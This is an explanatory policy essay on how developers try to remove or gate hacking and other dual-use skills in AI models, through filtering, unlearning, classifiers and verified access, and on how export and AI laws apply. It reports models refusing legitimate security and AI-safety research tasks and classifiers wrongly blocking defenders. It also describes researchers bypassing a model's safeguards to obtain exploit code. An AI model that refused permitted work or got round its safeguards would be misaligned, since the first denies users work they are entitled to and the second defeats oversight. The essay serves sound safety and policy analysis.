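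The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a task. Anthropic collaborated on the work but has not used GRAM in any Claude model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

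Roland and colleagues mention a further problem that also affects filtering. A larger model is still better at the removed subject than a smaller one, even though both methods leave it further behind an unfiltered model of its own size. If a developer used a million times as much computing as Rathi and Radford, and filtering had the same 7,000-fold effect, the filtered model would still predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 140 times Rathi and Radford's computing. The effect of filtering would probably be greater at that size, but nobody has measured it.

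A stronger option is to train against the unwanted subject throughout pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text, then used some of it in occasional training steps that made the model worse at predicting it. For a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring normal performance on medical text took over 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone. The method also somewhat reduces performance on the text the developer wants to keep, though this trade-off improved as the models grew.

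*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead lets the model learn the hazardous material but has it answer questions about that material only after a special marker, which the company's own software adds for approved uses. This preserves the knowledge for people who need it. The paper acknowledges that the knowledge is still there for anyone who gets around the marker. The method would be of little use for an open-weight model, because anybody running the model could add the marker.

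### Unlearning after training

Filtering training data doesn't help a company that discovers a dangerous skill after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model. One common method, RMU, adjusts the model's parameters so that text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled internal signals, while other text produces nearly the same signals as before.

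These methods can look very successful at first. O'Brien and colleagues found that a related method, circuit breaking, did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions. It also prevented the model from using a dangerous passage supplied with the question, which filtering failed to do. Combining the two methods resisted more kinds of attack than either alone, but not all of them.

But the effects of unlearning often don't last. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, undoing RMU took only about one-thirteenth as much further training as undoing token filtering. Roland and colleagues found that a different unlearning method mostly hid the knowledge, and the model could recover nearly all of it. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly wore off when they trained the model further on harmless text, so a customer might undo it by accident.

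Unlearning probably changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place. Pretraining spreads that knowledge over parameters that also serve other purposes. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that harmless and hazardous work share technical vocabulary and much of the model's internal processing, and that the two often diverge only in its later layers. Until those layers, the model processes a request to check a security patch much like a request to attack the same program. A small change to the model therefore leaves the dangerous knowledge recoverable, while a large one damages related useful knowledge.

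This weakness matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can train them further. A company that keeps a model's weights private can still use unlearning as one of several safeguards.

### Holding back one skill: Claude Opus 4.7

A developer might instead try to hold back one skill while improving the others. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, a week after announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but it did not explain how.

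Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known software flaws, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 73.8%. Between the two models, the score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro rose from 53.4% to 64.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Programming skill usually carries over to security, so the flat CyberGym score suggests that Anthropic's efforts to limit the model's security skills had some effect.

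Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, reported that Anthropic had "toned down" Opus 4.7's cyber uses, but the scores can't show that. The CyberGym score fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 of 1,507 tasks, which could easily be chance. Scores also fall for other reasons. Opus 4.7 scored 79.3% on BrowseComp, a test of web searching, down from 83.7%, and Anthropic never said it was trying to make the model worse at searching.

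Anthropic was trying to make the targeted gain negative in the sum *baseline + spillover + targeted gain*. The total was 0.7 points below the 73.8% baseline, but many combinations of spillover and targeted gain could produce that change. The spillover might have been 6 points and the targeted gain −6.7, or both might have been close to zero.

The next release gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic's efforts may have lowered Opus 4.7's score. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic did not train on cyber tasks, scored 78.8% on CyberGym, 5.7 points more than Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.7 would otherwise have improved on Opus 4.6 by a similar amount, Anthropic's efforts removed about 6 points. However, part of Opus 4.8's gain may have come from the return of a skill that Anthropic had been suppressing, which would make this estimate too high.

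Even a 6-point reduction would leave a model able to trigger nearly three-quarters of the flaws. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a developer can separate hacking from programming, and stronger evidence that doing so is difficult. The company had strong reasons to succeed and full control over the training, but its model scored almost the same as the previous one.

Anthropic avoided cyber training for Opus 5, but this doesn't stop a model from picking up cyber skills from its other training. The blogger thezvi thinks this choice is part of why Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at attacks. If so, withholding cyber training can delay the most specialised part of the skill, but the model still acquires the rest.

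### Classifiers and their false alarms

The remaining controls leave the skill in the model and restrict who can use it. Because jailbreaks can get past a model's trained refusals, many companies add safeguard classifiers.

Anthropic describes a two-stage system for Opus 5. A simple detector checks the model's internal signals in every conversation, which is practical because it takes little compute. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, whose output helps determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers mostly on examples of long agentic tasks, because such tasks could allow large-scale abuse.

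Anthropic's rules for Opus 4.8 divide cyber requests into three groups. The classifiers block requests that almost nobody makes for a good reason, such as writing a computer worm. They also block exploit development, which has some legitimate uses but could do great harm. They allow work such as vulnerability detection, where harmless uses are common.

These controls had a much greater effect than the attempt to reduce the skill itself, as Anthropic found by running the same tests with the safeguards off and on:

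| Test | Opus 4.7, safeguards off | Opus 4.7, safeguards on | Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws triggered | 73.1% | 7.1% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 1.2% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |

The tests did not measure what happens when a skilled attacker disguises the requests. The CyberGym result also shows that the safeguards hinder defenders. Software maintainers often need to trigger a reported flaw to confirm it is real, and with safeguards on, Opus 4.8 would hardly ever do this.

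False alarms are a serious problem because nearly all users are honest. Suppose 100 out of a million security requests are malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It will block 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so 99% of the blocked requests will be harmless.

Trained refusals have the same problem. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 refused to help with 33% of simulated AI safety research tasks, down from 88% for Opus 4.6.

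### Why Opus 5 may find flaws but not exploit them

Fable 5's classifiers blocked searches for vulnerabilities even when the user supplied the source code. For Opus 5, Anthropic removed that block but kept its blocks on exploit generation, penetration testing and searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs (the machine-readable form that customers usually receive).

Anthropic's reasoning is based on who usually makes each request. Programmers have their own source code and need to find its flaws before release. Someone who has only the compiled program is more likely to be an outsider, though some defenders also work from compiled programs. Writing an exploit helps attackers more than defenders, because a maintainer can usually fix a flaw without one.

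Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5's classifiers still caught nearly as large a share of harmful requests, so most of Fable 5's interruptions were probably on work that Anthropic later decided to allow.

The distinction between source code and compiled programs is less useful for open-source software, because attackers can download the code as easily as its maintainers can. Much of the world depends on such software, including Linux and large parts of web browsers. Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz, so Anthropic has allowed the part of hacking the model is best at. An attacker could use Opus 5 to find a flaw, then write the exploit themselves or with another model. The policy makes sense if a shortage of people to find and fix flaws holds defenders back more than a shortage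 of people to find them holds attackers back, but Anthropic has not published evidence of that.

### Rerouting and verified access

A company can make false alarms less disruptive by sending blocked requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's own apps send requests flagged by Opus 5's classifiers to Opus 4.8 by default. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it began sending biology requests blocked on Fable 5 to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so that scientists whose requests were blocked by mistake would get better answers.

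Rerouting requests to a weaker model is useful only if that model is much less dangerous. That was true for Firefox exploits, which Opus 4.8 completed far less often than Opus 5. But the fallback model gets stronger with every release, so Anthropic will eventually have to decide whether the fallback is still safe enough to answer requests the company blocks on its newest model.

Verified access is meant for defenders who need the full skill. Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program with Opus 4.7. Members can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions for work such as vulnerability research, and companies can apply to do penetration testing. Anthropic also restricts access to Mythos 5, while Fable 5 is on general sale.

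Verification favours people who can easily prove what they do. A bank's security team can, but a volunteer who maintains a small program used by thousands of companies may find it harder. Verification can also fail when access is stolen or resold, and some of the attackers in late 2026 were using resold access. None of these controls can protect an open-weight model, since anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

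O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining filtering with verified access. A company could train a model without the dangerous material and let it consult a restricted database when it works for trusted users. Filtered models can still use information supplied with a question, which is a weakness in an open-weight model but would be useful in a closed one. This approach would suit knowledge that someone can write down and look up, but it is less clear how a company could put a skill like debugging in a database.

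### Are facts easier to remove than skills?

The experiments suggest that, as a rule, facts are easier to separate from a model's general ability than reasoning skills are. The best argument for this is Ruis and colleagues' finding that models often rely on documents containing the answer when they answer factual questions, but on documents showing a method when they solve mathematics problems. A filter can look for the few documents that contain a fact, but a method such as tracing an error through a program appears in millions of harmless ones. Deleting the few arithmetic test problems in GPT-3's training text, for example, would hardly have hurt its arithmetic.

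The results on dangerous skills mostly agree. Filtering training data reduced biology knowledge to the level of guessing without a measurable loss elsewhere. In software security, Opus 5 became much better at finding flaws without being deliberately trained to. To remove that ability, a developer would have to remove much of the programming skill customers pay for.

The rule has exceptions. Specialised skills can lag behind when nobody trains for them, as Opus 5's exploit writing may have. GRAM also separated cybersecurity and a niche programming language from the rest of a model about as well as it separated virology. But predicting security text depends heavily on knowing names and terms, so a model could lose that knowledge and still be good at finding software flaws.

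Removing factual knowledge of one subject can also weaken a model's knowledge of related subjects. When Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens out of the training data, the model became slightly worse at biology. Dangerous virology is probably closer to vaccine research than medicine is to biology as a whole, so filtering it out could have a larger side effect.

The most serious objection to filtering is that a model can look up the missing facts, and a strong enough reasoner might work some of them out. A LessWrong post, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises this problem for removable knowledge. Filtering would therefore protect best against models that reason poorly, which are the least dangerous. Its protection should last longest for details that are hard to find and can't be deduced, such as the result of an unpublished experiment.

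O'Brien and colleagues instead distinguish between knowledge and tendencies. Filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from being toxic, because rudeness takes no specialised knowledge. They suspect that filtering works when an ability depends on precise information from a small part of the corpus. If they are right, filtering might remove rare exploit techniques even though it can't remove general skill at finding flaws.

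Nobody has tested the rule directly, because the experiments on facts used small models and mostly biology or medicine, while the evidence on hacking comes from commercial models with secret training data. A fair test would train two models that differ only in whether their data includes security write-ups, then give both a quiz on security facts and a set of unfamiliar programs to search for flaws. If the rule is right, the model trained without the write-ups should do badly on the quiz but find flaws almost as well as the other.

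## Laws written for purposes, applied to models without one

Developers can't yet remove a model's hacking skill without making it worse at programming, so governments have to decide how the law should treat such models. Export and product laws already cover many dangerous goods, but they often depend on what a product was designed to do, and that test is awkward to apply to a skill nobody intended to build.

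### Export lists and the words "specially designed"

The US Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use goods through a list. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number and describes a commodity, software or a technology. Many entries set a level of performance and cover any product that reaches it, whatever its maker intended. Others cover only products "specially designed" for some function.

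The regulations define that phrase in two stages. In the first, a product qualifies if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the entry. Parts and software for use with a listed product also qualify. The second stage excludes software that meets any of several exceptions. One exception covers general-purpose software whose developer did not know of any particular kind of equipment it would be used with. The developer has to prove this with documents from the time of development.

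Entry 4D004, for example, covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which roughly means programs that defeat a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. An official who wanted to apply the entry to Claude Opus 5 would have to reason as follows:

1. The model can write exploits, so it can generate intrusion software.
2. The model must have properties peculiarly responsible for this. Its parameters produce the exploits, but the same parameters also write web pages and fix ordinary bugs, and Anthropic says it gave the model no deliberate cyber training.
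3. If the official decides that the parameters qualify anyway, Anthropic can claim the general-purpose exception. Its records would presumably show a model developed for coding and office work.

Opus 5 would probably be excluded at the second or third step, even though on one of the hardest exploit tests it scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general sale.

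Deliberate security training could put a developer in a worse legal position. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify vulnerabilities, and records of that training might help an official argue that the company had modified the software for a controlled function. A company that openly trains a model to help defenders could therefore fare worse under the test than one whose more dangerous model learned to hack as a by-product. The test also gives companies a reason not to write down what they want a model to learn.

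### Products with an intended use

In US law, a product can be a medical device because its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Regulators infer that intention largely from labels, advertising and other statements. The EU's AI Act of 2024 similarly classifies many systems, such as those that screen job applicants, as "high-risk" based on the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

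Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why this approach suits AI built for one task. A system that predicts who will repay a loan has a clear goal, and its developer has past cases with known outcomes. A regulator can test it on cases held back from training, include the full range of applicants it will assess, and have someone else repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how well it does real work.

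A company can truthfully describe such a model as an assistant for coding and research, a purpose that does not include helping with a dangerous pathogen.

Product law partly addresses this problem through the idea of foreseeable misuse, which the AI Act also recognises. The idea can cover a skill that a developer expects but does not want, such as the malware writing that OpenAI in 2021 expected from Codex's successors. It helps much less with a skill that users discover after release.

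### Executive Order 14110

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which took a different approach. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that:

- trained on broad data, generally by predicting parts of that data;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- works in a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or would do so after easy modification.

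A model met the definition regardless of its developer's intentions, even if the developer had added controls to block the dangerous uses.

Nobody could test every model for every such task, so the order used computing power to decide which companies had to report to the government. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the thresholds as 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A common rule of thumb for language models shows how large these numbers are:

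*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | 40 billion | 9 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |

GPT-3's training compute was about 1/300 of the general threshold. Evo 2, the genome model whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, used about 20 times the biological threshold. But that threshold no longer applied when Evo 2 came out in February 2025, because President Trump had revoked the order on January 20.

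### The European rules

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It defines these models by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how the provider sells them, so a developer can't avoid the rules by stating a narrow purpose.

The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are mainly models with high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users.

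Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice lists offensive hacking and help with chemical and biological weapons among the risks that developers should assess, whether or not they wanted their models to have those skills.

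A model can fall outside a definition tied to the most advanced models without becoming any less capable. The model that is best at hacking today will be just as able to break into a hospital's network in three years, but by then it may be far behind the leading models. The computing presumption is useful here because its threshold doesn't change as other models improve.

### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

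The United States had no comparable statute when a dispute over a model's hacking skill led to export controls in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the same model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, to a small group of defenders. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

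The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Government officials took the report more seriously. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would essentially stop new releases across the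 industry if the same standard applied to everyone.

Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a particular company. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither requires the government to show what the item was designed for, so both avoid the "specially designed" problem.

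Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt and gets a reply never sees the model's weights (its parameters) or source code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has exported the model. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it.

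Commerce could reply that distillation lets foreign users copy a model's skills from its answers. But the Harvard Law Review notes that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from its compiled code, and the regulations don't treat giving that code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

The government might have a better case if it controlled particular answers instead of the whole model. Export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks some outputs, such as those that enable a cyberattack, could arguably qualify. This theory suits skills acquired as a by-product, because an official would only have to judge what the answer contains. But the letter named two models and no outputs. It also covered every foreign person, although the military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries.

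On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Three days later, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls.

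Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It flags harmless coding requests more often, so settling the dispute inconvenienced ordinary programmers too.

Naming two products let the government act within days, but it left unclear which model would need a licence next. Opus 5, released six weeks after the letter, had much of the same skill, but the controls would not have covered it even if they had still been in force.

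### A government test for hacking skill

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order with a more systematic method. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave three agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking skills and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then offer such a model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

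A test like this works well for skills acquired as a by-product, because officials don't need to know how the model learned to hack. But the order covers only hacking, and developers can't check a model against a classified test themselves. The process is also voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences for AI models. The Commerce Department imposed such a requirement ten days later under a different law.

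The voluntary process can also delay a release. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

### Three bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), under all three a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. As described, the bills would cover a model because it is advanced and use evaluations to help determine whether it is dangerous, without relying on what the developer meant it to do.

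The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the version introduced in July bases a developer's duties on its size and focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. The duties include independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised version in November added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI trains a more powerful successor by itself.

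The definition of "catastrophic risk" could matter a lot for by-product skills. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws in California and New York with an earlier draft from the same federal legislative effort. The state laws require the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident, but the draft did not. If criminals used one model to break into 2,000 small businesses, at a cost of $1 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but a law that looks at single incidents might treat it as 2,000 minor ones.

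The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Licensing lets the government catch an unexpected skill before the model is released, but only if evaluators test for it.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists required safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement refers to "frontier" models without defining them. Officials could presumably use the emergency power against a model whose by-product skill is discovered after release, since the power depends on the danger and not on the developer's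 intent.

All three bills concentrate on the most advanced models, while British officials found that attackers in late 2026 were often using cheap open models. Rules for new leading models could still delay the next dangerous skill, but they would do little about skills that have already spread.

### Military use of commercial models

The older concern about "dual use" is that civilian technology will be used for military purposes. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the debate about AI and weapons of mass destruction has distracted policymakers from existing military uses, especially surveillance and target selection. They point to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, AI systems used in Gaza that contributed to many civilian deaths. They see these systems as a precedent for how armed forces might use general-purpose models, although the systems are not general-purpose themselves.

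Khlaaf and colleagues argue that companies train commercial models on huge amounts of text about real people, some of it gathered for purposes such as advertising, and that the same information can help an army find and track someone. An adversary can use a commercial model for this, or extract some of the training data by querying it. An army that builds its own systems on a commercial model also inherits that model's weaknesses. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep personal data out of commercial models and to keep military systems separate from them.

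Removing personal data from training sets would help less now than it would have in 2024. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified most of its test users by searching the web, so the names did not have to be in the training data. Separating military models from commercial ones has a clearer benefit, because a flaw planted in a commercial model could not then affect a weapons system. But it would not stop an adversary from using the commercial model.

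The main objection is that armed forces now depend on civilian development. A military that developed its own leading model would have to pay the full cost, without commercial customers to share it, and would probably still fall behind an adversary that bought commercial models.

A dispute in 2026 partly tested this dependence. The US Department of Defense and Anthropic disagreed over the use of Claude for military purposes and domestic surveillance, and in September the department said it had stopped using the company's products. It had even removed them from the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse battlefield data. The department can evidently drop one supplier, but it may not be able to manage without any.

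Separating military models from commercial ones is more practical for some tasks than for others. A small model can recognise ships in photographs without a commercial chatbot, and Gupta and Reddie's *The LLM Mirage* gives several military examples of this kind. Summarising intelligence reports and writing software are open-ended tasks, and a separate military model for them would be much more expensive.

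The AI Act's exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes is another purpose test. It is hard to apply to a general model used by both an army and millions of office workers.

### Computing, tests or uses

Wang and colleagues think regulators should mostly target how people use AI and what effects it has. Writing children's stories, drafting contracts and screening tenants carry different risks. A rule for the underlying model has to ignore the details that make each use risky and rely on technical properties such as computing power, which are easy to measure but often poor indicators of harm. They recommend using such proxies sparingly and looking at the whole chain of events that leads to an injury.

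This is convincing for banks, employers and landlords, who operate openly and can follow rules about how they use AI. It is less convincing for hacking, which is already illegal, because someone willing to commit that crime won't be put off by a rule on AI use. The developer, however, is one identifiable company that can restrict thousands of misusers at once. The advice to look at the whole chain still applies, because DNA suppliers can screen orders and organisations can repair their software whichever model an attacker uses.

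Khlaaf and colleagues, who reject computing thresholds more bluntly, go too far in saying that the thresholds falsely link computing power with capability. Ren and colleagues found a strong correlation between training computation and models' hazardous knowledge. A computing threshold also has the practical advantage that it can be applied before training starts, when a developer knows roughly how many operations the run will take but has no model to test.

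But a fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the gains that Patel and Han measured from better text and better model designs can be multiplied together, the computing needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 44 between 2019 and 2025, or a factor of about 1.9 each year. At that rate, a skill that took 10^26 training operations in 2023 would take about 1.5 × 10^25 in 2026. Distillation lets developers produce the same skill below a threshold even sooner.

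Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but their results depend on the testers' prompts and tools. People can also disagree about what a result means, as they did in the Fable 5 dispute, where Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic has since proposed that companies judge a bypass partly by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow. This is sensible for a single case, but it could weaken the standard over time, because a series of models that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last can lead to one that nobody would have approved at the start.

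The table applies a test of the developer's purpose, the European computing threshold and a test of the skill itself to four cases. The developers haven't published computing figures for the three large models, so those entries are estimates.

| Skill | Did the developer aim for it? | More than 10^25 operations? | Would a test of the skill find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 writing exploits | No | Probably | Yes |
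| GPT-5.3-Codex finding vulnerabilities | Partly | Probably | Yes |
| Drug-design model listing toxic molecules (2022) | No | No | Yes, if small models have to take it |
| o3 locating photographs | Apparently not | Probably | Only after somebody thinks of the test |

A sensible law would combine these methods. It could use the computing power spent on training to decide which developers must test their models before release, and the test results to decide which restrictions apply. Small systems in fields such as biology would need a separate trigger, like the lower threshold in Biden's order. Because tests can miss skills that nobody thought to look for, a regulator would also need the power to reopen a decision after release and a way to learn of new discoveries, such as coordinated disclosure. That power would be of little use once people had downloaded an open-weight model.
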